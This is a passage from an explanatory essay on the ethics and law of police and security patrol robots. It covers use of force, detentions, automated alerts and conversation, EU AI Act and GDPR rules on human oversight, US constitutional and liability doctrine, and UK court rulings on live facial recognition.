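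Sinclair suggests that virtual reality could give the operator a fuller sense of the scene, but that the more immersed she is, the less she may benefit from being away from it.

A calm operator can also misjudge a situation. EFF argues that an officer at the scene usually has better information about dangers and chances to calm things down. But sometimes a camera gives the operator a better view. In Chula Vista, California, someone reported a man waving a gun, and a police drone operator saw that it was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way. The drone did not need a weapon for the operator to help in this way.

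Enemark argues that even a perfectly calm drone operator might use too much force because the drone has no gentler option. Officers on the scene mostly use their hands, for example to push someone back or hold an arm. A drone can't do this, so its mildest force may be a Taser, a rubber bullet or a chemical spray. It also can't handcuff a suspect who decides to surrender. Ground robots with arms may eventually have more options, but a wheeled patrol robot can do little except speak through its speaker or use its weight.

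If operators really are calmer, that supports stricter rules for them. An operator who is not in danger cannot claim self-defence. The ethicist Jenkins, interviewed in Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop*, says that the argument for lethal force is significantly weaker, and may disappear, when only a robot is threatened. A post on the blog Duck of Minerva adds that a robot able to deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas instead. In Dallas, police had about two hours between the gun battle and the explosion, so split-second fear can't explain their choice of a bomb.

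UN guidance is cautious about remote force but does not rule it out. Enemark recounts that, in a 2016 report, two UN rapporteurs advised "great caution" with remote-controlled weapons at public assemblies. Later guidance from the UN's human rights commissioner would authorise less-lethal remote weapons only if their use is sure to comply with human rights law. Enemark objects that neither document explains how police could ensure compliance. He doubts that they could in a crowd, where tear gas affects everyone and people may grow angrier at a machine they can't confront. One of the rapporteurs, Christof Heyns, has argued that armed police robots would require new rules on force.

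### Force without a human decision

Isaacs and colleagues treat autonomous lethal weapons in policing as a "non-starter". The weapon could malfunction and kill an innocent person, and American police are already hard to hold responsible when they harm someone. EFF points out that face recognition, gunshot detectors and number-plate readers regularly produce false alarms that send armed officers to the wrong people. With an autonomous weapon, no officer would arrive first and notice the mistake. Investigators might then have to get past the manufacturer's trade secrets to find out what went wrong.

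One argument against letting patrol robots use force is that a machine may be unable to follow the rules on police force. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, considers the ethical problems of designing robots that use violence against people. An earlier draft, *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, explains that aiming and firing a gun is comparatively easy to automate, but deciding that force is necessary requires judgements about what a person can do and intends to do. These judgements depend on social expectations that are hard to put into software. The machine would also have to recognise people who need different treatment. For example, a deaf man who walks away from a loudspeaker may look exactly like someone refusing an order.

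Sinclair thinks programmers could handle part of the decision to use force by listing the relevant factors, such as whether the person has a weapon, obeys orders or stands near others, and making the robot do nothing unless every condition is met. A human partner could interrupt it. Under those limits, which matter because less-lethal weapons sometimes kill, he would let the robot use such weapons autonomously, but never firearms.

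Perception software has improved greatly since 2016, so Asaro's technical doubts are weaker now than when he raised them. His other objection is about which rules a robot should follow, so better software wouldn't resolve it. He argues that many American rules on the use of force are so permissive that a robot following them perfectly would be dangerous, and that matching the record of human police would be a terribly low standard.

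### Stopping and detaining people

A police stop temporarily takes away someone's freedom to leave. Isaacs and colleagues say that robots don't yet conduct stops, though some scholars expect them to. *Policing Police Robots* suggests that safer detentions by robots could reduce injuries to suspects as well as officers. A robot also has no fear of the person it stops and needn't frisk anyone for its own protection. The next section covers the legal question of whether lawmakers should extend officers' powers to robots at all.

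The ethical case against robotic stops is mainly about trust. People are more likely to accept police authority if they think an officer has treated them fairly, and Isaacs and colleagues expect a robot's appearance, degree of automation and way of communicating to affect that judgment. A four-legged robot may be especially unwelcome in Black communities where police used dogs against civil-rights protesters. Isaacs and colleagues conclude that robots perhaps shouldn't conduct stops, or should do so only under a human officer's supervision.

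The safety argument depends on how people would respond to a robot's orders, which is not known. If they obeyed a robot as readily as an officer, and felt no worse treated, the argument would be fairly strong. If they ignored it or panicked, the robot would have to let them go or call for force, which would cancel the benefit. Surveys about imaginary robots are weak evidence of how a frightened person would react to a real one at night.

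A patrol robot can detain someone without any legal authority to do so. Suppose the car-park robot stops between the person by the clinic wall and the only gap between two parked vans. The software may have chosen that spot for its camera angle, but the person can't leave. The Policing Project's rules would forbid a police robot to intentionally obstruct someone's movement without consent, except during a rescue or to keep people away from a hazard. This case falls outside the rule because the obstruction isn't intentional. A better rule for patrol robots would require them to leave a clear way out whenever they approach a person. The company could build that requirement into how the robot chooses where to stop.

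### Conversations in which the speaker is unclear

A voice from a patrol robot could belong to an operator, a specialist at a call centre, a recording or a language model. The Policing Project has its rule on conversations because people should know that they are talking to a human and who that human is. People need to know this because they decide what to reveal based on who is listening. The person by the clinic wall might tell a nurse why she is there but not a security company that keeps recordings.

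Automated conversation has advantages. Software could answer immediately in the person's own language while the operator is busy with another site. Someone looking for the exit would not have to wait several minutes for a human. An automated voice could also announce that it is automated, which would remove the deception.

However, the announcement would not tell her who will receive her words or give her anyone who can make an exception. Someone has to decide whether to call an ambulance if she says she feels faint, and someone has to be able to withdraw the order if the voice tells her to leave and she explains that she is waiting for a lift. Isaacs and colleagues make a related point about arrests, that having a robot do the talking does not reduce the danger of coercion and may increase it.

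Whether a human is needed depends on what the conversation can lead to. Software that is clearly identified as software could reasonably give directions. A person who gives her name and employer should ask people what they are doing, give orders and respond to requests for help. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that mental-health and addiction specialists, instead of police, could answer some emergency calls by watching a drone's video. A patrol robot could also connect people to such specialists, as long as it makes clear who the specialists are.

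### Minor rules and near-perfect enforcement

Police in Singapore have used robots against smoking in prohibited areas, and English authorities have used drones against illegal dumping. Because robots don't get tired, they could catch far more minor offences than an officer on foot. Supporters also hope for fairer enforcement. Human officers disproportionately stop and arrest Black Americans, whereas a robot could report every driver who commits a particular offence, or none.

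Isaacs and colleagues doubt that more enforcement is always good. Legislators wrote many minor laws without expecting the police to catch everyone who broke them. The public might welcome perfect enforcement against lorries that block bus lanes but hate it against jaywalkers. Fines and suspended driving licences can also seriously harm a family that needs its car for work.

Even if a patrol robot treats every driver on a street equally, policing won't become much fairer if the robot visits only some streets. Someone still chooses where robots patrol, so automation may only shift discretion to that decision. If police send robots mainly to poor neighbourhoods, the robots will record more offences there, and Asaro warns that those records can then justify sending more robots.

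Isaacs and colleagues propose building leeway into how robots enforce rules. Speed cameras can already ignore drivers who exceed the limit by less than ten miles per hour. Similarly, a robot could report a car in a no-standing zone only after fifteen minutes, or only if its owner has done it before, and could ignore a dropped wrapper but report a dumped sofa. They also suggest reconsidering penalties, because deterrence depends on both the size of a fine and the chance of being fined. In a hypothetical example, a $100 fine that reaches one offender in twenty costs an average of $5 per offence. If a robot catches every offender, a $5 fine has the same average cost, while keeping the $100 fine raises the average penalty twentyfold without a vote.

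Fixed leeway handles small offences better than offences committed for a good reason. If a robot issues tickets after fifteen minutes, a driver who spends sixteen minutes helping a sick passenger into the clinic would still get one, while a driver who has learned the threshold could leave after fourteen minutes every day and avoid one. An officer could see what was happening and let the first driver off. With the robot, a person would need to review the case before the ticket goes out, and would need to see the passenger as well as how long the driver stayed.

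## Laws that require a human decision

European Union law already restricts robots that issue parking tickets with no human review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them, as a fine does, or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. A town that wanted fully automatic tickets would probably need such a law. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

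A separate rule, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, applies when police and other authorities handle personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. It obliges member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A state can make an exception only by law, even if the person consents, and that law must give the person at least the right to human intervention.

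Both rules depend on the word "solely". Under guidance that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. The operator who confirms an alert in three seconds has the authority, but she may consider little of the data, so her click might not take the decision outside Article 22.

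In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it described its method only in outline, treated the rest as a trade secret, and said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise the agency could deny responsibility for the decision, and the lender that made it couldn't explain the score.

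The ruling could matter for patrol robots. If a software company gives everyone in the car park a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and the security company bans anyone who scores above 80, the software company would struggle to argue that it only supplied a number. But Article 22 covers only decisions that affect people significantly, and sending a guard to take a look probably doesn't. It also doesn't cover the number-plate reader that records every car outside the clinic, because recording a car is not a decision about its owner.

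### Live facial recognition by police

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI outright. Its Article 5, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces with this year's changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally forbids police to use "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public. The main example is live facial recognition, where software compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. Police may use it only for these purposes:

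- to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the member state must first have passed a law that permits it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand and limit it to the period, area and people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency, police can start at once but must ask for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete everything. Nobody may base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on a match.

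A person therefore has to decide whether the system may scan anyone, and then whether to act on a match. The first decision matters more for privacy, because a judge can prevent the scan by refusing permission.

The prohibition covers only law enforcement, by police or on their behalf, which leaves large gaps for private patrols. The car park counts as a public place under the Act, and would even if a private company owned it. But a security company that matches faces there with its own list of banned visitors is outside the prohibition, though the GDPR still restricts its use of biometric data. If police gave the company a list of suspects, it would probably be acting on their behalf. Member states can extend the prohibition to private users, according to *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the European digital-rights network EDRi. The prohibition also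 covers only the use of these systems, so a manufacturer can still sell a robot with the feature.

The real-time rules also don't apply when police store the robot's video and search it for a face the next day, but the law counts short delays as real time to prevent evasion. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, police will generally need authorisation for targeted searches of stored video, either in advance or within 48 hours.

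Two other prohibitions in Article 5 affect what a robot may flag. Nobody may use AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits that a person will commit a crime, but AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so an office patrol robot can't report which employees look angry.

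### What human overseers must be able to do

The AI Act's general rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that a system's provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour.
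2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

If the loitering detector were high-risk, its maker would have to explain clearly to the operator that it does little more than time how long people stay. The operator would also need a way to overrule it and to stop the robot safely, for example without leaving it across the clinic's ramp.

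None of this requires that any decision be left to her. A company could comply while the robot acts alone for most of the night, as long as someone competent can monitor and stop it. The amount of oversight the law requires depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that "support" includes enough time to look at an alert, though this isn't explicit in the text. The number of sites each operator monitors would then be a legal matter as well as a staffing one.

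Article 14 does require human decisions for remote biometric identification systems. If one of these systems recognises someone, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. For example, if the robot matched the person by the clinic wall with a list of people banned from the site, the operator and a colleague would each have to confirm the match before anyone sent a guard. The recitals, which explain the law's aims and which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

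Requiring a second person to confirm a match helps if the two judge independently, but two people who each spend three seconds on the same blurred picture could easily make the same mistake. The law also lets EU or national legislators drop the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A security guard might therefore need two people to confirm a match before removing someone from a car park, while police in the same country could need only one before making an arrest.

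Regulators still have to work out how to check compliance with human oversight requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the operator has a stop button and attended a course, but finding out whether the operator notices wrong alerts would require a test that includes some.

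### Dates and coverage

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed it through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists as signed on 8 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, a year later than planned.

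The European Parliament's research service attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Its timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

The prohibitions on live facial recognition and on predicting crime from profiles have applied since February 2025. So has a duty to train staff, though the 2026 amendments weakened it. Companies used to have to do their best to ensure that people who operate AI had sufficient knowledge of it, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required makers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Some systems that the law authorises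 for fighting crime are exempt. Article 50 would require most talking patrol robots to identify themselves as machines, but not to connect people to a human.

Robots already in service when the high-risk rules start may not have to follow them at first. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover existing systems only if their design changes significantly after that date, but systems for public authorities must eventually comply either way.

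Many patrol robots may never come under Article 14. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and certain police risk assessments, but not patrol robots or loitering detectors. A private company's rule that flags anyone who stands still for five minutes is therefore probably not high-risk. But the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring a person's intentions from biometric data, which covers physical and behavioural characteristics. If the company replaced its timer with software that infers hostile intent from the way people walk, the new software would probably be high-risk. The timer is not subject to the same legal oversight, even though it can send a guard to the same person for a worse reason.

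Makers may also argue for an exemption. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A company could say that an alert only prepares the operator's decision, but records showing that the operator confirms nearly every alert within seconds would be good evidence against that.

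The driving software comes under different law because a robot is also a machine. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendments took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The software that keeps the robot from hitting pedestrians could therefore face oversight requirements under machinery law, even though the software that flags people as suspicious faces none.

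### Three questions about police robots in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of these European rules. The Constitution still limits what police may do through a robot, but most of its detailed rules on policing assume that an officer is present. Lawmakers could extend officers' rules to robots, and Isaacs and colleagues propose three questions for deciding when they should:

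1. Should robots perform this function at all?
2. Is there a reason to give robots the same latitude as officers?
3. Would a robot cause the harms that the existing rules are meant to prevent?

Rules that constrain police, such as the need for a warrant, usually carry over to robots, because an arbitrary search is no less harmful when a robot conducts it. Rules that give police powers often don't carry over, because courts granted many of those powers to officers who face danger and have to decide in a split second.

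Since the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling in *Terry v. Ohio*, which governs "stop and frisk", a police officer may briefly detain someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime and may pat down their outer clothing if the officer reasonably suspects that they are armed. Concern about public trust already counts against letting robots make such stops. If lawmakers allowed them anyway, a robot operated from another city would still not need the power to frisk. The legal scholar Ric Simmons, whom Isaacs and colleagues cite, notes that the frisk rule exists to protect the officer. The limits on stops should still apply to robots, since being held without good reason, or for too long, is just as bad when a robot does it.

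The answer is less clear for powers that also protect bystanders. After arresting someone in a home, police may sweep it for other dangerous people. Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing a robot to do this only if officers have reason to believe someone else is there. One could also defend robotic frisks as protection for the clinic's visitors, but a robot that detects a possible gun can call officers, who would have their own reasons to frisk.

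In the frisk argument, Simmons assumes that the police had grounds for the stop. If software picks out the person, it is unclear whether its alert can provide those grounds. Under *Terry*, officers must be able to point to specific facts. An officer could point out that a man stood by the clinic wall for five minutes at two in the morning, though that fact is weak. A software score of 87 out of 100 doesn't describe what he did, and a court can't weigh it without knowing how the software works and how often it is wrong.

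Even a fairly accurate detector could be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people linger in a car park over a year, and 20 of them are planning a theft. The detector flags 90% of the thieves and 5% of everyone else, which makes 18 thieves and 499 others, so only about one alert in 29 concerns a thief. American courts have not set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, but it would be hard to justify detaining someone on odds like these. An officer could improve the odds a great deal by looking for further facts, such as whether the person is trying car doors.

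Isaacs and colleagues say there is no evidence that robots judge suspicious behaviour, threats or deception better than people do. They think automating a patrol route may be justified but automating these judgements is not. Software has become much better at describing what a camera sees since they wrote in 2023, but a better description of a man standing still, for example, would not explain why he was there.

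They also warn that extending officers' rules to robots would not be enough. Those rules already leave police underregulated, and robots can do things that officers can't, such as compiling a record of everyone's movements.

### Bills, and a proposal for operators

In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues found little regulation of police ground robots. The bills they list would have banned the use of force by robots in New York, required local approval for armed robots in California, and restricted police robots to narrow circumstances in Rhode Island. By contrast, twenty states regulated police drones, mostly by requiring warrants to collect evidence.

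Few such laws for ground robots have followed. The Massachusetts and California bills against armed robots, described in the previous section, failed. When Governing reported on the subject, a New York bill was pending that would also have prohibited unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", which could cover a 400-pound patrol robot. In *Robocops to the Rescue?*, Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) still found significant gaps in the rules that left police departments with little guidance. They support police robots as a way to reduce violent encounters, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the lack of rules.

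These bills concern the use of force, or whether police may use robots at all. As Isaacs and Governing describe them, none would require a person to choose a patrol route or confirm an alert. Elected officials may not get to decide whether police acquire robots. New York's police bought Knightscope and Spot robots with money from seized assets, so they didn't need the city council to approve the spending.

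The Policing Project's proposal, by contrast, would have human operators decide where a robot patrols and how it deals with people, leaving it to handle only obstacle avoidance. The system would log the operators' commands. Other rules would make the operators' decisions easier to check. Police would normally have to announce in advance where a patrol robot will go and why. After each deployment, they would disclose what the robot did, what kinds of data it collected, which analytics they used and whether they took enforcement action against anyone. An outside body, such as a state attorney general, would run routine audits. The Policing Project suggests that courts and policymakers consult research on how people interact with robots to define how much control is "reasonable".

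If police had to announce in advance how the robot flags people, as well as where it goes, the disclosure could also cover the five-minute loitering rule, which the command logs would not record.

### Who answers for harm

An American who sues a police officer for violating constitutional rights often faces qualified immunity, a doctrine courts created to give officials room for reasonable mistakes. It protects an officer unless the facts show a violation of a right that was "clearly established" at the time. Isaacs and colleagues explain that, in practice, the victim needs an earlier case with nearly identical facts. One man sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his hands raised. A previous ruling had forbidden releasing a dog on a person who was lying down, but the court decided that the earlier case was too different.

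Robots make it harder to find a matching case, because police can point to each new sensor, feature or use to distinguish earlier cases. The first person a robot traps between two parked vans will probably not find a precedent. Isaacs and colleagues expect that victims may sue manufacturers instead.

Qualified immunity protects individual officials, not the city that employs them. A victim who sues a city over a constitutional violation must generally show that the city's policy or custom caused the harm. A written patrol plan could help the victim show this, because the five-minute rule is city policy if the city adopted it. Someone harmed by a private security company can usually bring an ordinary negligence claim, to which qualified immunity does not apply.

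For police robots, Isaacs and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by what went wrong. If the robot works as designed but police use it for a harmful purpose, police should be liable. The maker may share the liability if it could have foreseen the misuse and did not build in a lock to prevent it. If the robot malfunctions during a suitable task, for example by driving into a pedestrian, courts could presume that the maker is at fault. Police should still be responsible for sending the robot somewhere too risky. Their example is New York's patrol robot in a crowded subway station with narrow platforms. If the robot achieves its goal in an unexpected and harmful way, for instance by catching a robber but injuring bystanders, both police and the maker might be liable.

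Isaacs and colleagues also propose that the more autonomously a police robot operates, the more liable its users should be. They want to discourage police from leaving robots unsupervised to make judgements about people. With self-driving cars, by contrast, responsibility tends to shift from the driver to the maker as the car takes over.

This would work best if the liability fell on the agency. An operator who covers too many sites can't hire more staff, so personal liability would give her a reason to be careful but not the time. American police employers usually pay their officers' damages anyway. Isaacs and colleagues also suggest a compensation fund for victims who would lose in court. Makers and buyers of police robots would pay into the fund, which would be modelled on the American one for people injured by vaccines.

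In Europe, a person injured by a defective robot can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. An updated EU directive explicitly treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Being watched or wrongly flagged is not an injury under that directive, but the GDPR lets people claim compensation, including for distress, from an organisation that uses their data unlawfully.

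The table sets these rules against the six decisions in a patrol. "Now" means that a rule already applies.

| Decision | EU law | US law | Proposals, not law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where to patrol | The AI Act doesn't reserve the choice to a person | No general rule that a person must choose | Policing Project: an operator decides, and police announce the location |
| How to move | Machinery rules; new AI requirements due by August 2028 | Ordinary liability for accidents | Policing Project: the robot may avoid obstacles by itself |
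| What to record or analyse | Now: police need prior approval for live facial recognition, except in emergencies | Constitutional limits on searches; some states require warrants for drones | Isaacs and colleagues: a warrant to track a person's movements over time |
| Whom or what to flag | Now: no crime prediction from profiling alone. From December 2027: two people verify biometric matches, with possible exceptions for police | No general rule that a person must check an alert | Isaacs and colleagues: don't automate judgements of suspicion |
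| What to say to people | Now: most AI systems must be identifiable as AI | Police must warn arrested people of their rights before questioning them | Policing Project: only a named human may hold a conversation |
| Whether to intervene | Now: no solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Police need reasonable suspicion for a stop | Isaacs and colleagues: no robotic stops, or only under an officer's supervision |

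## Laws that limit where a robot may go and what it may look at

Homes have more legal protection from surveillance than anywhere else a patrol robot is likely to pass. American police generally need a warrant to search a home, and Isaacs and colleagues would apply the same rule to a robot that enters without consent. This rule limits entry, and a judge or the resident can lift it.

A robot on the pavement may still sense what is inside a home, and American courts have treated some sensing of this kind as a search. *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) concerned thermal imaging of a home, *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) a drug-detection dog at a front door, and *United States v. Taborda* (1980) a magnified view of a home's interior. Isaacs and colleagues cite the first two cases to argue that police should need a warrant before a robot outside a home uses thermal imaging or sensors that can smell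 drugs or explosives. They are more tentative about zoom lenses. They suggest that existing case law on police flights over homes may be too weak for modern drones, so lawmakers may want to require a warrant for looking far into a room.

For the car-park robot, the choice of sensor can therefore matter more than where the robot stands. From the same spot, its ordinary camera records the front of the flats roughly as a passer-by sees it, while its thermal camera may show which rooms are heated. A judge approves the search of a particular home for a particular reason, so police could hardly get a warrant for every flat the robot passes every night. They would have to keep the thermal camera pointed away from the building or switch it off along that side, neither of which the geofence around the forecourt does.

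The constitutional rule behind these cases applies only to government, so a company guarding its own car park could use the thermal camera without violating the rule, although other privacy laws might apply. In this example the town owns the car park, so a court might decide that the company is acting for the town and must follow the rule.

State drone laws add some protection, mostly through their warrant requirements, but by 2023 only Illinois and Minnesota had addressed facial recognition on drones. Isaacs and colleagues also found that many states had no rules on how long police could keep drone footage or whether they could run number-plate recognition on it. These laws therefore restrict viewing and recording more than analysis, and a judge can usually lift the restriction. They also cover only aircraft, so a state could require a warrant to film a back garden from above but have no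 equivalent rule for a robot that films it through a gap in the fence.

Article 15 of EU Regulation 2019/947 lets member states create geographical zones for drones on grounds of privacy as well as safety. A zone over a block of flats could keep drones out of the air above it until the authorities changed the zone, but a drone just outside could still zoom in. French rules restrict what drones may film, and they cover the entrances to homes as well as the interiors. Anyone in the street can see a front door, but filming it creates a record of who comes and goes, which a ban on filming interiors alone would not prevent. Both sets of rules cover only drones, so a robot on wheels could film the same door without breaching them, though the GDPR would still apply to the footage.

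A robot's wifi receiver, like its cameras, can collect data from across a boundary. In *Robots in the Age of Digital Surveillance*, Guariglia quotes the robot maker Knightscope as saying that its robots log devices that emit a wifi signal within nearly 500 feet (about 150 metres), including how long each device stayed and how often the robot had recently detected it there. Switching off the wifi receiver would be much simpler than keeping the clinic's patients out of such a log by distance alone, which would require the town to set a no-go zone of about seven hectares around the clinic door, an area larger than most car parks.

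### How much choice police have over place

English courts have most directly considered where surveillance is allowed in cases about live facial recognition. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of the technology on a street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. The Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) depended on the European Convention on Human Rights' requirement that any interference with private life be "in accordance with the law". A rule fails this test if its scope depends in practice on the will of the officials who apply it.

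The judges found that officers had too much discretion over where the cameras went and who went on the watchlist, the list of faces that the software looks for. One watchlist category, "other persons where intelligence is required", could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had used the system at all types of event, including concerts, sports and indoor arena events. The judges objected that this described past practice and set no rule for the future. The statement also didn't require officers to have reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the location. A senior officer usually made the decision, but the judges thought the choice of location was still left to individual discretion.

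The Court of Appeal declined to write a better policy. It suggested that a clear rule on who may go on the list might settle most questions about where police could use the system, because they would go where they had reason to expect those people. The judges also considered it crucial that the system automatically deleted the data of everyone who didn't match, almost at once and before any person saw it.

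*Bridges* therefore limits how police analyse images more than where they go or what they view. Officers could still stand in the same street and take photographs, which the judges regarded as less intrusive than facial recognition. The ruling required police to publish adequate criteria before using the technology but didn't ban it from any place, so a force could comply by writing a better policy.

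### A grid of hexagons over London

London's Metropolitan Police adopted such a policy in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who patrols the streets to keep young people out of violence, and Silkie Carlo, director of the civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch, were already suing the force. In February 2024, near London Bridge, its software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He later received a settlement, and he and Carlo redirected their challenge to the new policy.

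In April 2026 two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, upheld it. The policy permits live facial recognition in three kinds of place:

- at a "hotspot" for crime or missing persons, or on access routes within about 300 metres of one
- at or near critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to safety
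- at a location where specific intelligence suggests that a person eligible for the watchlist is likely to be.

To find crime hotspots, the Met lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to opposite corner. It scores each hexagon by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they occurred, and adjusts the score for the neighbouring hexagons. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Officers may also use intelligence or "operational experience" to judge this.

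The two sides disagreed about how much of London that opens up. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research working for the claimants, estimated that 47% of the police district could count as a hotspot, or 85% with access routes included. The Met put hotspots at 25%, or 7.6% after it removed rivers, private buildings and other places where it couldn't put a camera. When Utley recalculated using only roads and paths, he got 62% with access routes included.

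Part of the gap probably comes from the word "or" in the definition. If an area can qualify through either its crime rate or the growth in its crime, between 25% and 50% of areas qualify, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If the two measures were unrelated, the share would be 1 − (0.75 × 0.75), or about 44%, which is close to Utley's estimate. A single ranking gives 25%. The 7.6% and 62% figures also seem to measure different things, because the first is a share of all London's land and water, whereas the second appears to be a share of its roads and paths. The second is more useful for estimating how often someone might walk past a camera.

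The judges, Holgate and Farbey, refused to admit Utley's reports as evidence. They reasoned that whether a policy is lawful depends on whether it lets officers act arbitrarily, not on how much of a city it covers. The Met's officers may use facial recognition only in permitted cases, and they must build the watchlist by rules and show that each use is proportionate. The judges called this "a long way from Bridges". They also accepted "operational experience" as a criterion, because it meant the force's collective knowledge rather than one officer's hunch.

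That reasonably answers the question they faced, but it leaves open whether the Met should scan so many places. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Afterwards, Big Brother Watch asked supporters to help fund an appeal.

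The judges' reasoning is weakest on whether the people on a watchlist need a connection to the place where the cameras are used. In 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, the average watchlist had 15,537 names. The Met accepted that some categories, such as people wanted by the courts, need no connection with the area. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, replied that these extra names don't make the scan more intrusive for innocent passers-by. But their judgment reports a test in which the software wrongly matched about one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 names, and only one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. The Met has since made its matching threshold stricter, which reduces errors, but a passer-by is still more likely to resemble somebody on a longer list.

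The policy is also written for cameras that stay where officers put them. A patrol robot moving at three miles per hour would cross a hexagon in about five minutes. If it carried facial recognition, someone would have to authorise a route instead of a location, and the software would have to stop matching faces whenever the robot left the permitted area. Drones and officers' body cameras raise the same problem, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) predicts that facial recognition will become part of both.

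### A promised test of who might be present

The British government intends to put some of these limits into an Act of Parliament. It consulted on them from December 2025 to February 2026. In its response that November, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promised a statutory framework for police and other public bodies. Under the plans in the accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), police would be able to use facial recognition in an area only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" there. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules, and businesses that use facial recognition against crime would get their own legal code.

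How much the rule on place would restrict officers depends on the watchlist. According to figures the Equality and Human Rights Commission gave the court, the system identified on average 0.06% of the people on the list in each deployment, or about nine people out of 15,537. With a list that long, an officer could honestly believe that somebody on it might turn up at almost any busy place. The rule would be much more restrictive if officers had to name the people they expected and give a reason, as the Met already must when it relies on specific intelligence. In *Bridges*, the judges described a stricter standard, under which officers would need reasonable grounds to think that people on the list will be present.

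By mid-November the government had not yet brought its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses. The second question matters to private patrol companies because the restrictions in the Met's policy don't bind them.

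### Clinics, schools, worship and protest

Under the Met's policy, some places are inherently sensitive because a person's presence there reveals something about them. These include hospitals and clinics, places of worship, legal advice centres, polling stations, schools, care homes and places where people meet their elected representatives. Under the policy, a place can also be more sensitive at some times than at others. For example, people may expect more privacy at a sports ground when it serves as a private members' club than on the day of a major match.

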